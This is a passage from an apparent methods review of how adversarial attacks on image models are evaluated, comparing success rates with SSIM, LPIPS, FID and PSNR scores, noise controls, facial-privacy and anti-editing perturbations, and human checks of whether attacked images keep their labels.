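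In the second round, two of the top five teams had a success rate of 80.0% but scored 66.27 and 56.37. Dividing by the success rate gives combined quality terms of 0.83 and 0.70. If FID alone lowered these terms below 1, the teams' FIDs were about 63 and 101. If LPIPS alone did, their LPIPS scores were about 0.36 and 0.45. The published scores don't show whether FID, LPIPS or both lowered the terms.

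People judged the images in the final round, but the organisers again multiplied success by quality. For each of 5,000 photographs that fooled the classifier, five people voted on whether it still showed the same thing, and five rated its quality. If a photograph passed the vote, the organisers divided its average quality rating by 5 and added the result to the team's total.

The fourth- and fifth-placed teams had nearly equal scores, 1,816 and 1,805, but success rates of 95.5% and 78.4%. Dividing each team's score by its number of successful images gives those images an average quality of about 1.9 out of 5 for the fourth-placed team and 2.3 for the fifth. The winning team scored 2,210 with an average quality of 2.85, which implies a success rate of only about 78%.

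*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) describes the winning attack. For each image, the attack raised ε in steps from 4/255 to at most 64/255, stopping once a separate group of models gave the correct label a probability below 1%. The hidden classifiers then had a good chance of failing too, and images that were easy to attack received only small changes.

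Reporting each term separately makes such trade-offs visible. *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE* (Xiang, Liu and Zheng, 2021) does this for an attack that modifies a compressed version of the picture's fine detail. Against the classifier Inception-ResNet-v2, the attack succeeded on 91.0% of images, compared with 96.0% for PGD at 8/255. Its FID term was 99.96%, compared with 97.83% for PGD, which corresponds to FIDs of about 0.2 and 8.6. The LPIPS terms were almost equal. Multiplying the terms would have put PGD ahead, by about 94 to 91, despite its higher FID.

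### Limiting SSIM or LPIPS instead of a norm

Researchers can also build the quality limit into the attack. The attacker's problem then becomes:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to SSIM(x, x + δ) ≥ ζ

ζ is the lowest SSIM allowed. This limit applies to each image, so an attack cannot make up for a badly damaged picture by leaving another one untouched.

*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) shows why a limit on SSIM might help. Two attacks altered the same handwritten "3" from the MNIST dataset, and the changes were almost equal in size by three norms. Their ℓ2 lengths, for example, were 2.69 and 2.67. One result, with an SSIM of 0.39, was nearly unrecognizable, while the other, with an SSIM of 0.58, was still easy to read. A limit on any of those norms would barely distinguish the two images, but a minimum SSIM of 0.5 would reject the first and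 allow the second.

An SSIM limit is harder to enforce than an ε. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attack can move each pixel value back into its permitted range, but SSIM depends on many pixels together. Hameed and György therefore set separate minimums for SSIM's brightness term and its contrast-and-pattern term, and penalise the attack when it falls below either. Minimums of 0.95 and 0.90 would guarantee an SSIM of at least 0.855, but would also exclude an image with terms of 0.99 and 0.88, whose SSIM is 0.871. Because the attack uses penalties in a difficult search, it may not find the best image that meets the limits.

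Against a hardened MNIST classifier, the SSIM attack succeeded on almost every image, while PGD succeeded on only 7%. But PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the SSIM attack had no such limit, so these rates don't compare the attacks at equal image quality. A fair test would compare their success rates at the same SSIM.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021) instead limits a distance based on LPIPS. One of its attacks takes gradient steps and uses an approximation to bring the image back within the limit. Another penalises the distance during the search and enforces the limit at the end. This distance leaves out LPIPS's fitted weights and takes the square root of the summed differences, so its values are not LPIPS scores. The square root alone would make a limit of 0.5 correspond to an LPIPS of 0.25.

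Attacks that limit LPIPS distance can compute it with features from a separate network or from the classifier under attack. If each classifier supplies its own features, the same limit may allow very different amounts of visible damage for two classifiers. A comparison between models therefore needs one fixed network to measure the distance for all of them.

Perceptual limits also determine which kinds of attack a test includes. A strict SSIM limit can rule out even a slight rotation, and a model that fails on rotated images will then appear robust. As with ε, attacks may use different amounts of the allowed distortion, so papers still need to report the quality of the attacked images.

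### DASH: a penalty instead of a limit

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, treat SSIM as part of the attack's objective instead of setting a strict limit. DASH combines ten existing attacks:

1. Run all ten on the image, and include the unchanged image as an eleventh option.
2. Take a weighted average of the results.
3. Pass that average to the next stage, which repeats the process with its own weights. The main version has three stages.
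4. Adjust the weights on a set of training images to reduce 1.3 × (probability of the correct label) + (1 − SSIM).

The number 1.3 determines how much image quality can be traded for success. Lowering the correct label's probability by 0.10 justifies a loss of up to 0.13 in SSIM. The researchers say this setting worked well across their datasets, but another value would favour a different balance.

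They tested DASH on models from RobustBench, with 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives results for one model trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The second success rate averages five tests, one on the unprocessed attacked images and four after processing meant to remove the perturbation, such as JPEG compression. AdvAD and DiffAttack use diffusion models to make less visible changes. CW, by Carlini and Wagner, penalises the ℓ2 size of the change instead of capping it.

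| Attack | ASR, no processing | ASR, average of five tests | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 | 45.7 |
| DiffAttack | 77.5% | 77.2% | 0.912 | 0.0169 | 42.3 |
| AutoAttack | 82.6% | 76.8% | 0.921 | 0.0167 | 41.7 |
| CW | 100.0% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 | 32.5 |
| DASH, one stage | 72.9% | 51.9% | 0.985 | 0.0027 | 16.2 |
| DASH, two stages | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.946 | 0.0115 | 43.3 |
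| DASH, three stages | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 | 41.1 |
| DASH, five stages | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.929 | 0.0209 | 48.3 |

Three-stage DASH averages more than 20 points higher than AdvAD across five tests and scores better on all three quality measures, so this result holds however the measures are weighted. The comparison with CW is less clear. Without processing, both attacks succeed on every image at almost the same SSIM, but DASH has a slightly lower LPIPS and CW has a much lower FID.

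DASH's clear advantage over CW is that its images still fool the model after processing. Nafi and colleagues explain that CW's objective stops strengthening the misclassification once the label has flipped, while DASH keeps lowering the correct label's probability. They tried several settings for CW but report only the best. Results across a range of settings would show whether a stronger CW setting could also fool the model after processing, and how much image quality it would lose.

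The rows for different numbers of stages give a rough curve of success rate against LPIPS for DASH. Going from two stages to five raises the average success rate by only half a point but nearly doubles LPIPS. The ℓ∞ attacks inside DASH have a budget of 7/255, but each stage starts from the previous stage's output. If each attack measures its budget from the image it receives, the total change after several stages can exceed 7/255. In that case, another attack limited to 7/255 would not have the same budget as DASH.

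The result also depends on which attacks DASH can combine. With only PGD, MI-FGSM and CW, average success was 98.2%, but SSIM fell to 0.908 and FID rose to 60.3. Adding more attacks did not always help. A pool of nine attacks had a lower success rate and worse scores on all three quality metrics than a pool containing six of those attacks and the unchanged image.

In the supplement to *DASH*, replacing SSIM with LPIPS in the objective barely changed the average success rate. But SSIM fell from 0.944 to 0.923 and LPIPS rose from 0.0139 to 0.0155, so the version trained on LPIPS did worse even on LPIPS. The weight on the LPIPS term may explain this. In the main version, 1 − SSIM is about 0.056, four times the LPIPS. If the researchers gave the LPIPS term the same weight as the SSIM term it replaced, it penalized changes to the image much less.

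The choice of measure can matter even more than the weights. The supplement also compares five attacks that query an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without seeing its internals. Of these, Sign Flip has the best LPIPS (0.0025) and the worst FID (57.6). It is the only attack that would meet an LPIPS limit of 0.01 and the only one that would fail an FID limit of 40.

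## Is a reported gain due to robustness or to damaged images?

Two papers can report different success rates and image quality because their attacks or models differ, or because the researchers counted successes and measured image quality differently. The published scores rarely show which explanation applies, but a few extra tests usually can.

### A change in the attack or in the model

Suppose an older attack succeeds on 60% of images at an SSIM of 0.85, and a new one succeeds on 80% at an SSIM of 0.75. The new attack may be better at finding perturbations, or it may succeed more often only because it damages the images more. To find out, researchers can run both attacks on the same model at equal image quality, with the same number of queries and the same knowledge of the model. If the old attack also reaches 80% at an SSIM of 0.75, the new one has no advantage. If it reaches only 65%,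 the other 15 points are a real improvement.

Papers about defences raise a similar question. Suppose attack 1 succeeds on 60% of images against model 1, and a later paper reports that attack 2 succeeds on only 30% against model 2, which has a new defence. Either the defence is stronger or the researchers tested it with a weaker attack. Swapping the attacks fills in the two missing results:

| Explanation | Attack 2 on model 1 | Attack 1 on model 2 |
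|---|---|---|
| Stronger defence | about 60% | about 30% |
| Weaker attack | about 30% | about 60% |

Values in between suggest that both changed. Researchers can use the same swap to tell whether a rise in the success rate comes from a better attack or a weaker model. The swap can still mislead if the defence interferes with how both attacks search, so researchers also need an attack designed for that defence and the checks for weak attacks described earlier.

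Sometimes the success rate stays the same and only the images get worse. The new model may need larger changes before it makes a mistake, or the attack may be changing the images more than necessary. Running one good minimum-norm attack on both models distinguishes these explanations, because the smallest change that causes a mistake is larger for the new model only if that model is more robust.

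Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, provide a striking example of how much the attacker's knowledge can matter at similar image quality. Their method, SpCon, checks whether a particular image generator made a picture. It passes the picture twice through the generator's autoencoder and measures how the reconstruction error changes between the two passes, separately for coarse and fine detail. The attacks altered pictures from the generator so that SpCon would no longer recognise them. AUROC here measures how well SpCon ranks the generator's pictures above others, and it was at least 0.9999 without an attack. These are the results at 8/255:

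| What the attacker uses | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different generator's autoencoder | 38.9 dB | 0.939 | 0.108 | 0.952 |
| SpCon's measurements, without its fitted statistics | 31.9 dB | 0.924 | 0.076 | 0.946 |
| Everything, including the fitted statistics | 39.2 dB | 0.944 | 0.076 | 0.147 |

The attacker with full knowledge damaged the images least, as measured by PSNR and SSIM, but pushed AUROC far below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Even at 1/255, with a PSNR of 50.7 dB, AUROC fell to 0.31. The different number of generators, two in the top row and seven in the others, cannot explain the gap in AUROC. The seven AUROCs in the bottom row add up to only 1.03, so the two generators from the top row average at most 0.515 there.

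A paper that reported only the first two attacks would make SpCon look very robust. Wang and colleagues point out that whoever runs SpCon can keep the fitted statistics private. The high AUROCs are therefore relevant, but only as long as the attacker doesn't have those statistics.

### Random noise of the same size

A noise control replaces the attack with random noise of the same size, to show how much error the image damage causes by itself. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong, 40% with random noise and 60% under attack. The attack adds 55 percentage points of error, but random noise alone adds 35, so the adversarial search accounts for the other 20.

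Suppose a second paper uses a larger budget and reports 75% error under attack. If noise at that budget causes 58% error, the gap between attack and noise has shrunk from 20 points to 17, so the extra damage to the images can account for the whole increase in error. But the gap is not a good way to rank attacks, because when noise alone causes 95% error, even an attack that always succeeds can add only 5 points.

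The errors under noise are still real. They show that the classifier handles damaged pictures badly, which is a problem for anyone who uses it on grainy photographs, even without an attack.

Comparing the results image by image can also reveal errors that the attack missed. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 400 of 1,000 test images under noise and 600 under attack, but classifies 30 of the 400 correctly under attack. The noise was within the budget, so a perfect attack would have fooled the classifier on those 30 as well. The true error at this budget is therefore at least 63%.

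Random noise can be "the same size" as an attack in several senses. If each pixel value changes by a uniformly random amount between −ε and +ε, the average squared change is only ε²/3, and PSNR is 4.8 dB higher than if every value moved by the full ε. At ε = 8/255, that is 34.8 dB instead of 30.1. Attacks usually push most values to the limit, so uniform noise damages the image less than an attack at the same ε, and comparing the two overstates the importance of the attack's search.

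Randomly flipping the sign of each change in the attack's own perturbation gives a closer match. Apart from clipping, this leaves both norms and the PSNR the same, but it turns a smooth pattern into noise, which can alter SSIM and LPIPS. Adding a perturbation that the attack computed for a different image keeps the texture. However, some perturbations fool a model on many images, so this control may still be partly adversarial.

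Noise of the same size can affect images and classifiers differently depending on its structure. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares types of noise with the same root-mean-square size before clipping. One type changes every pixel independently. Another only strengthens or weakens patterns already present in the picture's rows and columns, and it had a much weaker effect on the paper's mathematical measures of image structure. Independent pixel noise and noise arranged in rows or columns often made classifiers lose confidence or change their answers sooner. A paper that reports a noise control therefore needs to name the type of noise as well as its size.

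The number of random draws also affects the measured error. If researchers draw noise 15 times and count an image as an error when any draw fools the model, they are running a small random search, and the error will be higher than with a single draw. Repeated draws are useful, however, for estimating how far a score moves by chance, and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* uses 15 draws at the attack's ε to do this.

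Some papers use noise as the attack. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) tests a defence on pictures altered with Perlin noise, a cloudy pattern that computer graphics artists use for natural-looking textures. The pattern's settings are fixed, and the formula that adds it to a picture doesn't depend on the detector. A good result would show that the defence can remove this pattern, but it would be much weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker who computes a perturbation from the detector and the defence together.

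### Ordinary edits as a scale

Everyday edits give readers a scale for an attack's quality scores. This table adds SSIM to the LPIPS scores given earlier from *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*:

| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Saving as a JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

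The attack changed the images about as much as the crop did and eleven times as much as the JPEG did, as measured by LPIPS. It scored much better than the crop on SSIM, but SSIM penalizes even a slight shift, so that result is weak evidence that the attack preserved image quality. The JPEG is a better comparison for visible static because it leaves everything in place, and the attack scored worse than the JPEG on both metrics.

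Some attacked images also changed much more than the average. The highest LPIPS for a single image was 0.385, nearly six times the mean. The researchers describe the perturbation as small but say it is perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images.

Ordinary edits can serve as a control for errors too. If cropping changes a model's answer on 20% of images and an attack with a similar LPIPS changes it on 25%, ordinary damage can produce most of the attack's effect. But choosing the edit by its quality score alone is risky. Wang and colleagues applied pairs of edits to pictures and measured PSNR and SpCon's AUROC. Brightening a picture and saving it as a JPEG gave a PSNR of only 13.4 dB but an AUROC of 0.957. Shrinking it slightly and saving it as a JPEG raised the PSNR to 34.3 dB but lowered the AUROC to 0.768. SpCon relies on fine detail, which shrinking disturbs and brightening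 mostly preserves. Researchers therefore need to test the edits that pictures are likely to undergo in practice, including mild ones.

### Counting and measuring errors

Some reported gains come from counting images that the system already got wrong before the attack. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* attacks systems that judge whether a picture is real or which generator made it, trying to get a specific wrong answer. In 14 of the 64 cases in its image-quality test, the system gave the target answer before the attack. If these had counted as successes, an attack that did nothing would have scored 22%. The researchers excluded those 14 cases and reported successes among the other 50.

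The paper's transfer test gives the success rate both with and without the pictures that the model had already misclassified. The researchers computed the attacks on one model and tried them on another, which already accepted 11 of 128 AI-generated pictures as real. After the attack, it accepted 56 of the 128, or 43.75%. Without the original 11, the attack succeeded on 45 of 117, or 38.46%. In the opposite direction, the model labelled one of 128 real photographs "fake" after the attack, but it had already given that photograph the same label, so the attack caused no successes. The model had mislabelled six of the 128 beforehand, so the attack apparently corrected five of them, and leaving the pictures alone would have produced a higher score.

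Averaging image quality over only the successes can make an attack seem to damage images less than it does. Suppose an attack stops as soon as the label flips and otherwise continues to the full budget. It succeeds on 50 images, with an average SSIM of 0.95, and fails on another 50, with an average of 0.75. The average over successes is 0.95, but the average over all 100 images is 0.85. The average over all images can also mislead, as in the earlier example of an attack that returned the original picture whenever it failed.

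Average image quality over the successes matters to an attacker who can check each result before using it, while the average over all images matters to one who has to send every picture. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* labels the two separately. At 2/255, the median SSIM was 0.978 over the successes, and between 0.978 and 0.985 over all images in each of the four attack directions. The two are close because this attack tends to use a similar amount of its budget whether or not it succeeds.

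Another error is to measure an image before saving it. Attacks compute with fractional pixel values, but an 8-bit file stores only whole steps, so a change of 0.4 steps disappears and one of 0.6 becomes a full step. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, 7,042 of 120,000 attack results had perturbations that rounded away completely, so the saved file was identical to the original. Scores computed before saving would have included effects of changes that were not in the file. Rounding can also push a change over the budget. For example, an ε of 0.03 is 7.65 steps, but a change of that size becomes 8 steps in the saved file.

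Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by saving every attacked picture as a lossless 8-bit PNG and computing SpCon's scores and the image-quality scores from those files. They also checked that all 6,400 saved pictures were still within their budgets.

Mixed units cause larger errors. Many networks take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. On that wider scale, an ε of 8/255 is only four 8-bit pixel levels, so an attack that a paper lists at 8/255 may have had half the usual budget. The PSNR formula also needs a peak value of 2 on this scale, and leaving it at 1 lowers every PSNR by 6 dB.

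### Facial privacy: the wrong input and the wrong threshold

Even correct scores can be calculated on an image that the real system never processes. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found this problem in research on facial privacy, where people perturb their own photographs so that face-recognition systems cannot identify them. The attacker is the person in the photograph. A recogniser converts two faces into lists of numbers, computes the similarity of the lists (1 if they are identical), and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. The protection works if a protected photograph no longer matches a clean photograph of the same person.

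A deployed recogniser normally finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and crops it. Of the 13 published methods that the researchers examined, only TIP-IM, from 2021, was tested that way. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size or cropped a box around the face without aligning it. The researchers ran the same protected files through both procedures:

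| Protection | Success, whole photograph | Success, aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM at 16/255 | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Budget-allocating attack | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| TIP-IM at 12/255 | 17.8% | 42.9% |

The budget-allocating attack, an earlier method by the same researchers, makes larger changes where they matter most. Both columns in each row use identical files, so their SSIM, LPIPS and FID scores are the same. MI-FGSM's success rate fell by more than half, although the images and recognisers were the same. The ranking also changed. In a matched comparison of four methods, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points on whole photographs but fell within the range of the other three on aligned faces.

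The change in resampling caused most of the drop in MI-FGSM's success rate. When Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps one at a time, resampling lowered the rate by 26.6 points, cropping by 4.7 and rotation by 1.5. Shrinking a 256-pixel photograph to 112 pixels samples it at particular positions, and MI-FGSM had tuned its fine noise to those positions. On one recogniser, moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel cut its success rate from 66.0% to 10.5%. TIP-IM had the opposite problem because it computes its perturbation on aligned faces.

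The effect was larger on three newer recognisers that no attack had used to compute its perturbations. MI-FGSM's average success there fell from 40.9% on whole photographs to 1.9% on aligned faces. On Face++, a commercial service, MI-FGSM's actual success rate was 13.1%, compared with predictions of 72.0% from the whole-photograph test and 13.0% from the aligned-face test.

The thresholds were a separate problem. Researchers usually set the threshold so that only 1% of pairs of different people match. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four thresholds from 2021 or earlier, one for each common recogniser. At these thresholds, 0.8% to 2.0% of such pairs matched on aligned faces, but 2.3% to 5.4% matched on whole photographs. Photographs of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity scores.

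A threshold that is too low makes attacks meant to avoid recognition look weaker, because they need a similarity below it, and makes impersonation attacks look stronger, because they need a similarity above it. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the thresholds, the impersonation success in their own runs fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. Even before the correction, their DiffAM result was far below the 75.8% in the original paper, and they could not fully explain the gap.

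Success rates also made the input problem seem to depend strongly on the budget. For MI-FGSM, the difference between the two procedures was 2.7 points at 8/255, 22.2 at 16/255 and 5.2 at 32/255. At 8/255 the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of whole photographs, so its success rate had little room to fall, and at 32/255 it was so strong that it usually worked with either procedure. But the underlying difference in average similarity stayed between 0.028 and 0.037 at all six budgets tested. A 5-point gain near 0% or 100% can therefore reflect as large an effect as a 20-point gain in the middle of the range.

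The researchers then improved MI-FGSM by computing its perturbations partly on aligned faces, which raised its success on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%. They checked whether more damage had paid for this:

| MI-FGSM | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.641 | 26.18 dB | 0.318 | 91.5 |
| Computed partly on aligned faces | 0.633 | 25.87 dB | 0.297 | 100.0 |

Three scores got slightly worse and LPIPS improved. Differences this small are unlikely to explain a gain of 50 points, so the attack is better, not just more damaging to the images. In a second control, compressing unprotected photographs as JPEGs, even at low quality, never stopped the recognisers from matching them, so mild damage alone does not produce successes.

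The researchers counted a photograph as protected if the software found no face in it. That criterion makes sense for privacy, but an attack that simply ruined the picture would also meet it, which is another reason to report quality scores. To measure the perturbations, the researchers also had to shrink the clean originals again. The largest change was exactly 16/255 when they used the attack code's resizing method, but 53/255 when they used a different one, because the measurement then included the difference between the two ways of resizing.

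### Protecting pictures from AI editing

People can also add perturbations to a photograph to stop others from editing it with AI. The protected photograph should look like the original, but any edited version should come out badly. A low SSIM is therefore a bad result if it was measured on the protected photograph, but a good one if it was measured on the edited version.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, tested such a method on photographs of faces. For each budget, they compared the edit of the protected photograph with the edit the software should have produced. The table shows their results for SDEdit, a diffusion-based editor. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that combines scores from several image sizes. The second column gives the lowest PSNR the protected photograph itself can have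 at each budget, which is calculated as before and not taken from the paper.

| Budget | Protected photograph, lowest possible PSNR | Edited output, PSNR | Edited output, MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 31.26 dB | 0.852 |
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | 20.56 dB | 0.646 |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 19.67 dB | 0.583 |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 18.26 dB | 0.481 |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 17.08 dB | 0.405 |

The MS-SSIM of 0.646 at 2/255 measures the edited output, not the protected photograph. A reader who confuses the two will think that the method ruins the photograph, although no pixel value in it has changed by more than two steps. Low scores for the edited output are good here, but they don't by themselves make 16/255 the best setting. From 2/255 to 16/255, the PSNR of the edited output falls by only 3.5 dB, while the lowest possible PSNR of the protected photograph falls by 18 dB.

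Zhang and colleagues say their method balances effectiveness and visual stealth well, but they give quality scores only for the edited outputs. Their budget comparison therefore measures effectiveness but not stealth. To show the balance, they would also need to report SSIM or LPIPS between each protected photograph and its original.

SDEdit's edits of unprotected photographs reach an MS-SSIM of only 0.852, probably because SDEdit adds random noise before it redraws a picture. With protection at 2/255, the score is 0.354 below 1, but 0.148 of that drop occurs without any protection. The remaining 0.206 is 46% of the method's effect at 16/255. For StarGAN, a different kind of editor, the share is 58%. The smallest budget therefore provides about half of the effect at a small fraction of the possible damage, which is a better argument for the method than its results at 16/255.

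An edit can have a low MS-SSIM and still be a convincing picture if it merely differs from the expected one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report IL-NIQE, which estimates how unnatural a picture looks without comparing it with another. For SDEdit it rises from 28.2 without protection to 38.6 at 2/255 and 42.7 at 16/255, so the outputs look worse as well as different. Testing random noise at 2/255 would provide further evidence. If it spoiled the edits nearly as much, the editor would be sensitive to any disturbance, and the carefully computed perturbation would add little.

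## Does the attacked image still match its label?

An attacked image is invalid if people would no longer give it its original label. Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a horse until most people would call it a deer. If the classifier also labels it "deer", a standard benchmark counts an error because it still uses the original label, "horse". But the classifier's label matches the one most people would give, so the attack has exposed no weakness in the classifier.

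Invalid images become more common as models become more robust. An ordinary classifier relies partly on faint patterns that people don't use, so an attack can change its answer by adding what looks to us like static. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to these patterns. To change a robust model's answer, an attack has to alter the features the model still relies on, such as outlines and textures, many of which people use too.

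### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for invalid images among the failures of their own classifier, which had set a record for robustness on CIFAR-10. It labelled 93.68% of clean test images correctly. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it labelled 73.71% correctly, leaving 2,629 errors among the 10,000 test images.

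Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images, choosing from the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did the same. The team counted an image as valid if it met either of two conditions:

- At least two of the four raters gave it the original label.
- At least one of the three people gave it the original label with high confidence.

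A single unsure answer was not enough, because a guess among ten classes is sometimes right. By this rule, 1,902 of the images were valid and 727 were invalid.

For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. In their examples, a cat has come to look like a bird and a horse like a dog. They call the other invalid images ambiguous because those show no clear object.

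Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273, so the classifier's robust accuracy rises to 7,371 ÷ 9,273, or 79.49%. The attack success rate (ASR) changes more in relative terms. The classifier labeled 9,368 clean images correctly and the attack flipped 1,997 of those, for an ASR of 21.3%. If all 727 invalid images were among those 1,997, more than a third of the attack's successes were invalid, and removing them lowers the ASR to 1,270 ÷ 8,641, or 14.7%.

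The team also estimated how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. On average, each person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly. If people also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy would be 90.46%. Excluding invalid images raises the estimate to 96.46%, and the remaining shortfall comes from about 330 valid images that the average person mislabelled.

### How reliable is the count of 727?

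All three human raters belonged to the team that built the classifier, and another group might judge borderline images differently. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The raters were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean originals, which implies they mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. The attack may therefore not have caused every invalid image.

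The team checked only the images the classifier got wrong and assumed the other 7,371 were valid. If 300 of those were also invalid, robust accuracy would be 7,071 ÷ 8,973, or 78.8%.

Other researchers also can't simply delete the same 727 photographs from the benchmark, because AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for each model. A photograph of a horse may look like a deer after an attack on one model and still clearly look like a horse after an attack on another. Raters would have to check the attacked images again for every model.

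An invalid image also doesn't show that the classifier is robust on that photograph. The attack may have used the full 8/255 when a change of 3/255 would have fooled the classifier and left the horse recognisable. Robust accuracy is 73.71% if all 727 images count as failures and 80.98% if they all count as correct. Researchers could narrow this range by running a minimum-norm attack on the 727 photographs and showing people the images with the smallest changes that fooled the classifier.

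In May 2026, the classifier still ranked first on RobustBench's list of downloadable models, which Croce and colleagues maintain. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to a trained network to remove small variations in its features, and reports a higher AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%. RobustBench lists the *MeanSparse* model at 73.10%, probably because another attack lowered its accuracy further.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* later reported a more reassuring result for a very different attack, which lays geometric patterns over photographs. Six people, with no time limit, chose among ten classes for 25 images at each difficulty level, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every level. The attacked images therefore still match their labels, even though the patterns are designed to be visible.

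### Attacks that change what people see

Attacks on robust models can change people's answers far more than attacks of the same size on ordinary models. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs by running PGD on several versions of one network, some of them adversarially trained. People recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine broad classes, such as dog, bird or crab.

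With an ℓ2 budget of 30, attacks on the ordinary network barely affected how people classified the images, but attacks on a version adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 moved about 90% of answers away from the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class within the same budget did not have this effect.

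An ℓ2 budget of 30 is large, however. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each picture, it changes each value by about 20/255, which gives a PSNR of about 22 dB. An attack at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1. We therefore can't use the 90% figure to estimate how many images become invalid in that benchmark.

Short viewing times can also make people misread images that are still valid. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed the adversarial perturbations at ε = 32/255 on ten networks, with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye.

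Elsayed and colleagues found that hurried viewers made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones. To check whether image damage alone was responsible, they also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its picture. In the cat-and-dog test, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. But people with unlimited time generally still gave the pictures their original labels, so the researchers conclude that the attack fooled hurried viewers without changing the true class.

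A validity test needs to let people look at each image for as long as they want, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. Gaziv and colleagues found much the same effect at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste is a less likely explanation for their results, but they did not test unlimited viewing.

Although robust models and people share some features, they can still divide images into classes differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time. The average across classifiers had to be about 50%, since every human answer matched one classifier and contradicted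 the other, but a classifier that categorized the pictures as people do would have agreed with them more often.

The researchers also tested 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often. The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the study doesn't measure how often attacks produce invalid images. But it does suggest that a robust classifier is a poor substitute for human raters when checking whether an attacked image still matches its label.

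### When the label changes and the model does not

The opposite error occurs when a small change alters the true label and the model keeps its old answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such images invariance adversarial examples. A standard robustness test counts the unchanged answer as correct.

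They made these images from MNIST's handwritten digits. An automated method found the closest picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an image counted as a success if at least 70% of its raters agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale, the automated method succeeded on 37% of images and hand editing on 88%.

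The researchers then tested a model whose developers had proved that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change within that budget. On the automated images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change within the budget could alter the true label.

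Training for more robustness made this error more common. Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4, gave the same label as people for only 8% of the images whose labels had changed, compared with 51% for an undefended network. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

Bartoldson and colleagues project that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% as models and training data grow, close to the estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. They suggest that invalid images explain this limit, but the results above complicate that explanation. A model can score higher than people on a benchmark that keeps the original labels if changes that people notice don't affect its predictions, so invalid images may make a perfect score harder to reach without making it impossible.

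### Why no SSIM or LPIPS threshold is enough

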